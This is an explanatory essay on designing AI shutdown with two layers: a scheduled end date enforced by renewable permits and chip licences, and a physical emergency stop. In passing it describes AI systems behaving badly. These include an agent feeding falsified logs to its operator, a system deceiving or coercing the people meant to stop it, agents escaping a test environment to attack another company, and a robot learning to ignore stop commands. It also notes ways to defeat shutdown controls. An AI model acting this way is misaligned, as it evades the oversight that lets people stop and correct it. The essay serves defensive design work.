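# Combining a scheduled end date with a physical emergency stop in AI shutdown design

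## What the two layers are and what each can stop

AI shutdown design covers how people stop a running AI system and keep it stopped. One possible design has two layers, an end date and a physical override. The end date is set in advance, and after it a particular version of a model may no longer run. The physical override lets people stop the system at any time by acting on power, network links or hardware, without using the model's own software. The end date limits how long the system runs even if nothing seems to go wrong, and the override lets people stop it sooner.

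Both layers have ordinary precedents. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern models in use, records that OpenAI gives notice by email and on a public page before it retires a model. Emergency shutdown is much older, and *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with advanced models, points to its use in nuclear power, finance and elevators.

Published proposals for AI mostly address one layer at a time. *Silent Updates* (2026) covers how many days' notice providers give before retiring a model and how long they support one on average. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, focus on an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt AI development on demand. *Beyond Training* comes closest to joining the two layers. It puts retiring a version on a timeline and terminating a whole platform under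 one heading, but lists them as separate procedures. An account of how the layers work together therefore has to borrow from safety engineering, which designs protective systems for plants and machines, and much of that account is inference.

### What runs when a model is "on"

Training a model produces a file of weights, the stored numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, about the capacity of an ordinary external drive. The weights do nothing until an operator loads them onto processors. Each running copy is called an instance, and a busy service runs many instances of the same version at once.

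By Barnett's figures, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips that do most AI computing), while a single cluster of only a few GPUs can run the finished model. So a stopped model is fairly easy to restart if someone still has the weights. Someone usually does, because training spreads copies over many chips and saves intermediate versions, called checkpoints.

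Many AI systems are now agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. An agent combines a model with a program that carries out the actions specified in the model's output, using credentials (the passwords and digital keys that open accounts and services). *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) illustrates the distinction with an email. The model only produces a request to send the email, which isn't sent unless the program with access to the account executes the request. The model and the program may run on servers that belong to different firms. Stopping the model leaves the program running, along with any instructions already issued, while stopping the program leaves the model available to its other users.

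OpenAI's Control Room, a central stop system for research jobs that the company announced on 9 November 2026, has this split built in. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) reports that the software serving the model checks with Control Room before it fulfils a request, and produces no further output for a job once a person or a monitoring system has stopped it. The researchers' own job code keeps running and can keep sending requests, but it gets nothing back. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* gives the longest delay between instruction and halt as 35 seconds, which OpenAI attributes to the caching of authorisations. This is quick, but Control Room is still a software stop, and a physical override has to work even when the serving software does not.

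Some effects of an agent's actions continue after any stop. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* points out that if an agent has sent a payment instruction to another system, halting the agent may not cancel the payment. Engineers call the condition a system should be in after a stop its safe state, and an agent's safe state has to include the state of its unfinished actions. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of halting in a safe state, but Perez notes that the Act neither defines that state nor explains how to reach it.

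Other people may also hold copies of the model. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a firm licenses a developer's closed weights, adjusts them for its own business and runs the result on rented machines. The developer has no operational control over that system. Stolen or published weights are even further out of reach. Barnett argues that if a released model is small enough to run on unmonitored machines, preventing people from running it could become effectively impossible.

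### Pausing, shutting down, retiring and deleting

People use "turning off" for at least four operations, and the two layers do not achieve the same ones.

| Operation | What happens | What is left | Which layer achieves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Instances stop answering, and the operator means to resume | Weights, hardware, often the loaded model | The override, if people later reset it |
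| Shutting down | Instances end | Weights in storage, ready to load again | The override, at the sites it covers; the end date, if some mechanism enforces it |
| Retiring | The operator withdraws the version from use, as planned | Weights, unless the operator also deletes them | The end date |
| Deleting | Someone erases the weights | Any copy that person missed | Neither |

Pausing and shutting down differ mainly in what the operator intends, and that intention may change later. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Outsiders could not have known on 12 June whether this was a pause or the end of the product. Perez recounts that access then returned in stages, ending with the global redeployment of Fable 5 on 1 July,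 after Anthropic had trained a filter against the method of bypassing safeguards that had prompted the order.

Unlike both, retirement is planned. It involves no commitment about the weights, which a developer may keep for research or for a possible return. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem because copies are easy to make, training has already made many, and even tamper-proof logs would not rule out that someone had extracted the weights by measuring the hardware while it ran. An override that destroyed every chip in a building would still leave any copies on disks elsewhere.

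When a policy document sets an end date, the operator is supposed to retire the version then, and everyone else knows when to expect it. The date alone does not shut the system down, which takes a further mechanism such as a permit, a signed authorisation to run that lapses after a stated time unless someone renews it.

### The layers compared in one invented case

Suppose a developer releases one model version and serves it from two data centres. Each data centre holds a copy of the weights, runs many instances and has a physical override. Customers connect their own agent programs from their own servers. The end date is 180 days after release.

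| Property | End date | Physical override |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The calendar reaches day 180 | Someone judges that the system has to stop |
| Who must act | Nobody on the day, if the mechanism works; people set the date beforehand | A person with the authority and the means to stop each site |
| Speed | Up to 180 days after a danger appears | Potentially seconds once someone acts, plus the time it takes to notice and decide |
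| Reach | This version, wherever the date has force | The equipment at the two sites, whatever it is running |

The case for the end date is that it takes effect on a set day, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, an agent gives the firm running it falsified logs for several weeks, so the firm's own monitoring shows nothing wrong and its staff have no reason to use an override. The end date would still stop the agent on schedule, if it were enforced on the machines the agent used.

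The drawback of a scheduled end date is delay. If the hypothetical model becomes dangerous on day 20 and nobody notices, it runs for another 160 days. Safety planners can call this interval the remaining exposure, meaning the time a system keeps running after it should have been stopped. If the danger were equally likely to begin on any of the 180 days, the end date alone would leave an average exposure of 90 days, which is a very long time for a system that can send payments or break into networks.

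The override can cut the exposure to almost nothing, but the exposure also includes the time it takes to work out which system to stop. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and by Perez's account OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, even a perfect override in OpenAI's data centres would have been of little help.

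The end date applies to a model version wherever it runs, while the override works only at the sites where it has been installed. If the developer moves some instances to a third data centre on day 90, the end date still covers them, at least as a policy, but the override doesn't exist there until someone builds it. If the developer instead loads a newer version onto the original machines, the override covers it immediately, but the old end date doesn't apply to it. Neither layer can stop a stolen copy on someone else's hardware unless the end date is somehow enforced there too.

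A case with only two sites is also easier than many real ones. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down AI systems as relatively straightforward technically if they are contained in data centres, which is a major condition. The Indian Express (2026), in a survey of doubts about kill switches, notes that AI services are spread over many data centres around the world, with backup systems designed to keep work going through an outage.

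An override can also shut down too much. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) contrast disconnecting a single chip with disconnecting an entire data centre, and warn that broader interventions may cause more collateral disruption. Cutting all power to one of the two sites would stop the model along with every unrelated service in the building.

### The joint rule

With both layers in place, the system may run only while the end date has not passed and nobody has tripped the override. Either layer can therefore stop the system alone, and neither can keep it running once the other has stopped it. This rule follows from how the layers are defined and is not a published standard for AI.

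The model can restart only if the override has been reset and the end date is still in the future. Suppose the end date is day 180, and staff trip the override on day 170, investigate for two weeks and find nothing wrong. Resetting the override on day 184 does not bring the model back, because the end date has passed. If the developer instead extends the end date by 30 days while the override is still tripped, the model also stays off, because a later date does not clear the override. A sensible operator records the reset and the extension as separate decisions.

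The rule also gives the remaining exposure when both layers work. Let the danger begin on day $d$, let people need $n$ days to notice it and decide to stop the system, and let the override take $a$ days to act once they do. The system then runs on for

$$\min(180 - d,\; n + a)$$

days. With a danger on day 20 that people catch in three days, the override settles the matter in about three days. If they never catch it, $n$ has no limit and the answer is 160. With a danger on day 175 that takes ten days to notice, the end date gets there first, after five. The end date matters most when detection is slow, and its contribution is greatest late in the version's life.

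All this concerns whether a copy is permitted to run. A copy could still be running on day 200 in breach of the rule, and safety engineers have names for the ways this can happen.

### How a layer can fail

A failure on demand occurs when a layer is called on to stop the system and doesn't. Perez gives the example of a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, on 27 February 2026. His shirt tightened around his throat, and for more than twenty minutes riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, but the man died ten days later. The button itself did not fail, but the layer did if it includes the people who are supposed to press the button. This broader definition is more useful for a physical override, which works only if someone uses it.

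A false stop is a shutdown that happens when none was needed, such as when a prankster presses an escalator's stop button and makes riders fall. Measures that prevent false stops can make missed stops more likely, and vice versa. Perez reports that Washington's transit authority at first didn't publicise its escalator buttons for fear of pranks, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. With AI, a false stop largely harms customers. *Deployment Corrections* warns that shutting down a model can break the applications people have built on it and send them to competitors. The end date can also produce false stops. A faulty clock that ended the invented model on day 150 would cause one, but the stop on day 180 would not count as one, even for a harmless model, because everyone had planned for it.

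Sometimes one event or weakness defeats both layers, which engineers call a common-cause failure. In the invented case, a single administrator account might be able to change the end date and disable the override's remote controls, so anyone who took over that account could defeat both layers. Colgan and colleagues raise a related worry about the steps that come before cutting grid power. A developer may be unwilling or unable to act, or compromised, or people may fail to agree in time, and a capable system could cause all of these failures by deceiving or coercing the people involved. Multiplying the separate probabilities of these failures would then underestimate the chance that they all happen together.

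The standard remedy is diversity, which means building the layers on different principles, parts and people so that they are unlikely to fail together. For example, a wind-up alarm clock still works when a power cut stops the electric one. An end date and a physical override start out fairly diverse, since one depends on a calendar and the other on somebody's judgement and a switch. They can lose that diversity if the same small team signs extensions of the end date and holds the only keys to the switch rooms, because both layers then depend on the same people.

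## Setting the end date and the rules for extending it

The 180 days in the invented case are arbitrary, and a real designer would have to choose a number and defend it. The dates developers already set for retiring their models are a sensible place to start. However, developers set them mainly to manage products and computing capacity, so the dates reflect how much disruption customers will accept more than how long a model stays safe to run.

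### How developers retire models now

OpenAI sorts the models in its API (the interface other firms' software uses to access them) into three states. An active model has no retirement date, a deprecated model still works but has a shutdown date, and a model past its shutdown date no longer accepts requests through the standard API. Generally available models get at least six months' notice, specialised variants and image models get at least three, and previews sometimes get only two weeks. OpenAI reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons.

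Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models, according to its *Model deprecations* page. The 2024 version of that page, *Model Deprecations*, set the minimum at six months for all but the oldest models. Anthropic also publishes a date before which it will not retire each active model, which is 22 September 2027 for Claude Opus 5.5. Because the model may run for years after that date, the date doesn't limit how long it runs, as an end date meant as a safeguard must.

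The table shows how long some versions stay available in the two companies' APIs, counting from the date in each version's name, which can differ slightly from its release date.

| Version | Date in its name | Shutdown or retirement date | Lifetime | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months | 3 months |
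| Claude Haiku 3 | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 months | 60 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months | 61 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | 61 days |

GPT-4o's three months are half of OpenAI's minimum for generally available models, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in its list. In advice to users who miss an old model, Anthropic says models are usually deprecated around a year after release. The invented 180 days would be about half that.

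Models can disappear from a consumer product much sooner. GPT-5.5 launched in ChatGPT in late April 2026, seven weeks after GPT-5.4, which 9to5Mac dates to 5 March. Later that year, OpenAI switched ChatGPT's slower, more thorough settings to GPT-5.6 Sol and kept GPT-5.5 only as the default for quick answers. A user named ShaggyBeats, in *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?*, complained of having had no warning. By November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* no longer listed GPT-5.5. If that marks its withdrawal, the model lasted seven months at most in ChatGPT. Other firms' software can probably still use it through the API, because OpenAI's list of upcoming API shutdowns includes only a preview variant of GPT-5.5 for cybersecurity work.

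OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after users objected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some subscribers had told the company that they needed more time to move their work and that they preferred the model's warmth. OpenAI (2026) announced the second retirement on 29 January, to take effect 15 days later, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers kept it until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that people set up for particular tasks, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI will shut down the model in the API on 14 January 2027, eleven months after removing it from ordinary chats. Some developers may keep access even after that, because OpenAI sometimes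 lets them pay for dedicated capacity past a shutdown date.

API shutdown dates also change. The June 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives a GPT-4 preview's shutdown date as 26 March 2026 in one notice and 23 October 2026 in a later one. It also gives 23 July 2026 for a text-to-speech model, while the November list gives 6 January 2027. Neither list explains the difference, and one of the entries may be a mistake. Anthropic deprecated Claude Mythos Preview in June 2026 and had not set a retirement date for it by early December.

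None of this matters much if the date is meant to help customers plan, but a date meant as a safeguard needs firmer terms. Amazon and Google set their own retirement schedules for the Claude models they operate, so the same version can have different end dates depending on who serves it. The invented developer would need the same end date on every platform. OpenAI sets a better precedent by shutting down fine-tuned models, which customers have trained further for their own purposes, on the same schedule as the models they are based on.

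### What becomes of the weights

Retiring a model doesn't determine what happens to its weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews each model about its development and use before retirement and records any preferences, without promising to act on them. Its reasons include users' attachment to particular models, research on older ones, the possibility that models have welfare, and the way some models behaved in tests when they faced replacement.

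Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the whole process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chat service and to API users on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company has not committed to doing this for other models, because the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models served, but it hopes to make more past models available eventually.

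A model can be officially retired and still answer questions every day. That is harmless when a model is retired to free up chips, but it defeats the purpose of an end date meant to limit danger. Keeping the weights also means somebody has to guard them against theft after day 180.

The developer has good reasons to keep a retired model's weights anyway. Investigators may want to examine a version months after it stopped if they suspect it did something nobody noticed at the time. A mistaken retirement also does less harm when the developer can undo it, which makes a strict end date easier to accept. Since nobody can yet verify that every copy of a model is gone, a promise to delete would give limited assurance. The hypothetical developer should probably keep the weights but treat loading them again as running the model. Researchers would then need separate approval with its own short end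 date, and would work on machines with no connection to customers or the internet.

### Choosing the term

A fixed date is attractive because nobody can be talked into moving it. Pressure from paying subscribers was enough to bring GPT-4o back, and a large business customer would presumably have more influence. But if the replacement fails its safety tests on day 175, a fixed date forces the developer to either interrupt the service or release a model it doesn't trust.

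A renewable date avoids that, but renewal can become a formality. Reviewers who have approved several extensions without incident will find it hard to refuse the next one, even though a clean record is weak evidence about rare dangers. If a version has a 1% chance of causing a serious incident in any 180-day term, independently of the other terms, the chance of four terms in a row without one is $0.99^4$, or about 96%. Reviewers would almost certainly see a clean record even if the danger was real, so they need evidence from fresh tests. The version should also stop unless someone approves an extension, and a permit can enforce this.

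The term could be measured in use instead of days. Car makers often combine the two and recommend a service after a year or a certain mileage, whichever comes first. For a model, the natural unit is the instance-hour, which is one instance running for one hour. A thousand instances running around the clock would use a budget of 4.32 million instance-hours in 180 days. If demand doubled, the same budget would run out in 90 days. Counting use has some appeal because a busier model has more opportunities to do harm.

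But a use limit depends on an honest count at both data centres, and customers can't plan around a date that moves with demand. A use limit also misses dangers that grow with time, since people keep looking for ways around a model's safeguards whether it handles a million requests a day or a thousand. A single instance could also do serious damage while using almost none of the limit. The calendar is the better basis for the end date, and an unusual jump in use can be a reason to review the version early.

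Halving the term halves the longest time that an unnoticed danger can last. A shorter term also makes the developer review the version more often. But customers have to test and adjust their software for new versions more often, and the developer can do less testing on each one. If the developer has 400 staff-days for testing a year and replaces each version as it expires, a 90-day term leaves about 100 staff-days per version, compared with about 400 for a 360-day term.

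Another drawback is that retirement can swap a version with months of use for one with none. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two new versions that went wrong quickly. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too agreeable. In June it rolled back a version of o4-mini less than a week after deployment, when automated monitoring picked up a rise in flagged content. With a 30-day term, customers would spend much of their time on versions that new.

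A 180-day term is a defensible compromise for a model whose dangers are uncertain, although nothing in these records shows that it is the best length. If the developer publishes the end date on the day of release, customers get almost as much notice as OpenAI gives for its generally available models, which would not be possible with a much shorter term.

### Having a fallback ready

The developer has to decide what happens to customers' requests on day 181. Anthropic's API returns an error when a program requests a retired model, so any software that still depends on that model breaks. ChatGPT moved conversations that had used GPT-4o to newer models, which lets people keep working but gives them a model they may never have tried. A fallback is a model that the developer and its customers have already tested and can switch to immediately.

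The main reason to have a fallback is that it lets reviewers refuse an extension without causing an outage. Suppose a bank uses the invented model to screen payments for fraud. Without a fallback, a refusal would shut down the bank's screening, so reviewers would feel a lot of pressure to accept the evidence for an extension. With one, the bank would get somewhat worse screening for a while. The fallback also helps if someone trips the override on day 20, when customers have had no notice, provided that it runs on equipment the override leaves on.

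Switching between models is already routine. OpenAI says that subscribers to ChatGPT's $200 plan who reach the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro move automatically to a GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a limited transition period during which large customers can sometimes keep older models. But continuing a chat on a different model is much easier than continuing an agent's half-finished task, which the developer would have to test separately.

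Using the previous version as the fallback has two problems, though it seems the obvious choice because people know its faults. A method of bypassing the new version's safeguards may also work on the previous one. And if the developer releases a version every 180 days and sets each one to expire after 180 days, the previous version expires on the day the new one is released. A smaller, less capable model with a separate, later end date would avoid the second problem and might reduce the first. The developer could justify the longer term only if tests showed that the smaller model was less dangerous.

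Customers also need to know early which model the fallback will be. A reply in *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows that the company recommended GPT-5.5 as the replacement when it announced GPT-5's shutdown in June 2026. By November it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol. A firm that had spent the summer testing GPT-5.5 might have had to start again. The invented developer should therefore name the fallback at release and leave it unchanged. OpenAI advises customers to send representative requests to the old and new models and compare the outputs, speed and cost. The developer should also hold a rehearsal in which the fallback carries the full load, to check that there are enough chips to run it.

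### Whether a built-in end wrongs the model

All this assumes that ending a model's operation does the model no wrong. In *Synthesizing Methuselah*, Gibson (2024) considers whether designers may build a shutdown point into an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is conscious, matters morally as much as a person, and could run indefinitely with enough resources. He accepts that prudence favours doing so, but concludes that prudence isn't enough to justify the harm.

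The argument starts from the view that death is normally bad and postponing it is good. On this view, a designer who gives the AGI a limited lifespan is like someone who alters an embryo so that the person lives 40 years instead of 80. The AGI arguably loses more, because the person would have died eventually anyway. Some philosophers think mortality is good for people, because a deadline gives life urgency and an endless life might become unbearably dull. Gibson doubts that an AGI would benefit in the same way, since it need not procrastinate or get bored. The prudential reason for limiting its lifespan is the fear that an ageless tyrant might never lose power.

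The objection applies to a model only if the model has moral status. Anthropic says it is uncertain whether its models do, so the objection has some weight, though less than it would for a being that clearly matters as much as a person.

Gibson also assumes that the shut-off point harms a being that would have existed anyway. This assumption responds to the philosopher Derek Parfit's non-identity problem, which is that if a choice determines who comes into existence, it is hard to say the choice made that individual worse off. Gibson compares a shut-off point to a new trait in the same AGI. The comparison is plausible if designers add the shut-off point to a finished system, but less convincing for a commercial model if, without an end date, its developer would not have released it or would have trained a different one.

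Gibson discusses an irreversible shutdown, which is the biggest difference from the invented case. A developer that keeps the weights can run the model again, so retirement looks more like a long sleep than a death. That answers only part of the objection, because a model that nobody ever runs again has lost about as much as one whose weights are gone. The comparison with an ageless life is also doubtful. Companies already retire models after a year or two because of cost, so an end date set for safety may shorten a model's life by only months. A defender of the argument could reply that retiring models because of cost is also wrong.

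Governments quarantine people who may have a dangerous infection to protect others, even though quarantine harms the people confined and many of them turn out to be healthy. This is acceptable partly because the restriction is temporary and can be lifted in response to evidence. By the same reasoning, an end date is easiest to justify if the shutdown leaves the model's weights intact and the date can be extended on good evidence. Destroying the model on that date with no possibility of review would need a much stronger defence.

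### An extension rule for the invented case

The rule below is a design choice built from these considerations, and no developer has published one like it.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer publishes the end date and names the fallback |
| 120 | Last day to request an extension; staff have finished rehearsing the fallback |
| 150 | Reviewers decide, and no decision counts as a refusal |
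| 180 | The version stops, unless reviewers have approved 30 more days |
| 195 | Reviewers decide on a second 30 days, using new evidence |
| 210 | The version stops, unless they have approved the second extension |
| 240 | The version stops in every case |

Two reviewers from outside the product team must both approve an extension. They need results from the original safety tests and from new ones that reflect what attackers have learned since release. They also need a full record of incidents, a list of every place where the version runs, and recent proof that the override works at both sites. The product team may want more time because customers aren't ready, but that does not count as evidence that the version is safe. Either reviewer alone can move the end date earlier.

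The deadline for requesting an extension is day 120, because a request on day 179 would force reviewers to choose between reading the evidence properly and keeping the service running. The limit of 60 extra days matches the notice Anthropic gives before retiring a model, so it should be enough for most customers to finish moving. However, with an extension, a danger that nobody notices could run for 240 days instead of 180.

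To keep the version longer than that, the developer has to put it through the whole release process again, as if it were new. A well-understood model may be worth keeping for another term, and this rule allows that after full testing. Reviewers can't grant an extension while the override is tripped, so if an investigation runs past the end date, customers stay on the fallback while the developer decides whether a new release is worth the work.

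## Making the end date take effect without anyone's action

The extension rule sets the day on which the hypothetical model should stop. If enforcing that date depends on an engineer with a calendar reminder, the model will keep running if the engineer is ill or has left the company. It is safer to require permission to run that expires regularly, so that the model stops if nobody renews it.

### Death by default

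Cells in the body have a self-destruct programme, called apoptosis, that runs unless they keep receiving chemical "stay alive" signals. Sterritt (2011), in *Apoptotic Robotics*, argues that robots and other computer systems should work the same way. He calls apoptotic computing "strong" when a system self-destructs because the signal stops, and "weak" when it self-destructs on command.

Sterritt prefers the strong kind mainly because a termination command may never arrive. If a software agent carrying password updates ends up on a hostile machine, the machine's owner can block the command. He adds that an adaptive robot may learn to ignore a command that does arrive. This second reason holds only if the robot can't control what happens when the signal stops, because a robot that checks for the signal in its own software could learn to ignore its absence too. Sterritt therefore wants the control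 to sit outside the robot. For an AI model, this means that separate hardware or software has to end the instances.

Death by default also deals with software that people have forgotten. Sterritt retells a story about a university server called omega, which its operators retired. A few years later they gave the name to a new computer, and it began receiving email that other machines had been holding for the old omega, much of it three years old. Late email is harmless, but a software agent with valid credentials could deliver an obsolete upgrade in the same way. A forgotten instance of a retired model is a similar problem, because nobody will send a termination command to an instance they don't know about.

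The drawback of death by default is that a broken cable, or anyone who can block the stay-alive signal, can shut down a healthy system. Blocking a termination command, by contrast, leaves a dangerous system running. A false stop is easier to accept if the model has a tested fallback, and the stop needn't destroy anything. Sterritt allows for "quiescence", a kind of sleep, where death would be too drastic.

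### Four ways to enforce the date

The simplest method is a calendar entry, either a reminder for a person to shut the model down or a scheduled program that does it. This method is weak in Sterritt's sense. If the program crashes, the model keeps running, and if the program's list of servers leaves out the ones added on day 90, the model keeps running on those.

Another method is to encrypt the weights and have a key server stop releasing the decryption key after day 180. New instances then can't get the key from the server, but running instances already have the decrypted weights in memory and continue until something restarts them. Anyone who copied the key earlier can also still use it. Cryptographers have the same difficulty with programs meant to run only once. *One-Time Programs* (2022) explains that many designs for them require the program's author to give the user secure hardware,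 which is a big practical limitation.

A renewable permit covers the running instances, because each one needs a current permit to continue. A chip-level licence puts a similar check inside the processor, so the check applies to anything that runs there, including a stolen model.

| Method | What ends the run | If the mechanism breaks | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar entry | A person or a scheduled program acts on the day | The model keeps running | Instances nobody listed |
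| Expiring decryption key | The key server stops releasing the key | New instances can't start, but running ones continue if the key server fails | Copied keys and weights already in memory |
| Renewable permit | The last permit lapses | The model stops within one term if renewals fail | Hardware that doesn't check permits |
| Chip-level licence | The chip's allowance runs out | The chip stops within one term if renewals fail | Older chips without the check; it also stops other models |

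### What the hardware checks

The most detailed designs for permits come from work on offline licensing, in which an AI chip works only while it has a valid licence from a regulator but doesn't need a constant connection. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that runs in firmware, the low-level software built into a chip. It was meant for export controls, but the same steps could enforce an end date if another body signed the permits.

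1. The regulator writes a small file that names one chip, gives the licence a number and states how long the chip may run. The regulator signs the file with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.
2. When the chip starts, it looks for an unused licence in its memory. It checks that the licence names this chip, has a higher number than any licence already used, grants a sensible allowance and carries a valid signature.
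3. The chip records the licence number, so that nobody can use the same licence again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down while the chip works. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The public key stored on the chip isn't secret, so a thief who opens the chip learns nothing that would help forge a licence. Stealing the private key is much worse, because the thief can then produce valid licences indefinitely. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two thirds. Petrie's later design, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), would also keep the keys in tamper-resistant signing devices and use different keys for different batches of chips. Destroying every copy of the private key would permanently disable the chips, so the signer needs backups, although each backup increases the risk of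 theft.

The two designs also differ in how easily they could recover from a theft. The later one wires the public key into the circuit, so nobody can alter it, but presumably the owner couldn't replace it either. A firmware update can replace a key stored in firmware, but the chipmaker's signing key then becomes another target, since a thief could use it to issue firmware that skips the licence check.

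In both designs, restarting a chip wipes its unused allowance, so the chip needs a new licence before it can work again. This is inconvenient, but it avoids storing the allowance where an attacker could restore an old value and use it twice. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes counters that keep their value without power. Such a counter could save its value every hour and, using a little charge stored in a capacitor, once more when the power drops. A server could then resume where it left off, but the counter would need protection from tampering.

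Another weakness of the firmware design is that a chip can store several licences to avoid interruptions, so an owner could stockpile them and keep the chip running long after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. The later design makes this harder by having the chip generate a random number, called a nonce, for each licence request. The licence works only with that number.

### How long a permit should last

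Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, studied a similar problem in computer networks. Computers often keep local copies of files from a central server so they don't have to fetch them each time, but the copies become outdated when someone changes the original. A lease lets a computer rely on its copy for a limited time. In their example, a workstation gets a ten-second lease on a program file. Five seconds later it can use its copy without contacting the server, but after ten seconds it has to check again. Anyone who wants to change the file must wait until each leaseholder agrees or its lease runs out, so a crashed computer can delay the change by at most the length of its lease.

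A longer lease means fewer messages but a longer wait when something goes wrong. In the simplest case, where only one computer uses the file, a lease of $t$ seconds cuts the checking traffic to

$$\frac{1}{1 + Rt}$$

of what it would be if the computer checked every time, where $R$ is the number of reads per second. Gray and Cheriton measured an $R$ of 0.864 on their own system, so a ten-second lease leaves about 10% of the traffic. A thirty-second lease leaves about 4%, which is a small further saving for three times the wait. They concluded that ten seconds was a good choice, with total server traffic only 4.5% above what a lease with no end would give.

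Permits for a model have the same diminishing returns, although the terms are much longer.

| Permit term | Permits per server in 180 days | Longest run after renewals stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4,320 | 1 hour |
| 1 day | 180 | 1 day |
| 7 days | 26 | 7 days |
| 30 days | 6 | 30 days |

Extending each permit from one day to seven reduces the number needed per server by 154. Extending it from seven days to thirty reduces the number by only 20 more, and lets the model run for up to 23 days longer after the signer refuses to renew.

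A lost connection is a bigger concern than the number of messages, since computers can easily handle even hourly permits. A lapsed permit takes the service down, whereas a lapsed file lease only makes the user wait a moment. In a later design, Petrie therefore recommends licences that last for days, so that staff have time to restore the connection or send licences by satellite or on a storage device. OpenAI's Control Room is at the other extreme because it is meant for emergencies. In a two-layer design, the override handles emergencies, so the permit can take longer to expire.

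Chip memory can also limit how often permits change. One way to prevent reuse is to burn a fuse on the chip for each permit. Petrie estimates that current chips may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. With 100 fuses, weekly permits would use up the supply in 700 days and daily permits in 100, before the invented model reached its end date.

If permits have short terms, staff will write a program to approve all 180 of them rather than do it by hand. Those automatic approvals would confirm that the network is working, but not that the model is still safe. Weekly approval by a person would probably become a formality too. It is more honest to automate renewals openly and prevent the signing device from issuing any permit that runs past the end date. Reviewers can then concentrate on deciding whether to extend that date.

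### Telling the time

Petrie's firmware design counts clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, instead of using dates. His example licence allows $10^{15}$ cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.65 billion cycles a second. The count is hard to cheat because slowing the ticks also slows the chip. But someone could save a licence for a year and still get a week of use from it, so a cycle count alone can't enforce an end date.

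A real-time clock, which tracks the date, would solve this. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using one to make licences expire so that people can't stockpile them. They warn that an attacker might slow the clock by changing the temperature or interfering with the power supply. The clock also needs a battery to keep running while the chip is off.

Gray and Cheriton point out that a computer with a slow clock may keep using a lease after it has expired, while a fast clock only causes extra traffic. With permits, a slow clock lets the model run too long and a fast one causes a false stop. If the invented developer set a clock on each server at release and one ran 1% slow, that server would reach "day 180" about 1.8 days late.

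It is better for the signer to track the date and for the server to measure only how long each permit has run. A seven-day permit on the same slow clock would overrun by about 1.7 hours, and the error wouldn't build up because each permit starts a new count. The count should begin when the server generates the nonce. If it began when the permit arrived, someone could hold back a permit issued on day 173 and deliver it on day 200. The server can also count clock cycles and stop at whichever limit comes first, so it would still stop if an attacker froze the clock but left the chip running.

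This makes the signer's clock the most important one. If someone set it back a month, the signer would keep issuing permits after day 180. The signer should therefore compare several independent time sources and reject any date earlier than one it has already recorded.

### Putting the check inside the chip

A permit that the developer's own servers check has no effect on servers elsewhere. The 2024 paper *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* considers building controls into AI chips in general. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes one option, an extra processor that holds a digital certificate, which a regulator might have to renew periodically. HotHardware also notes that such controls could attract hackers or help governments shut down projects they dislike.

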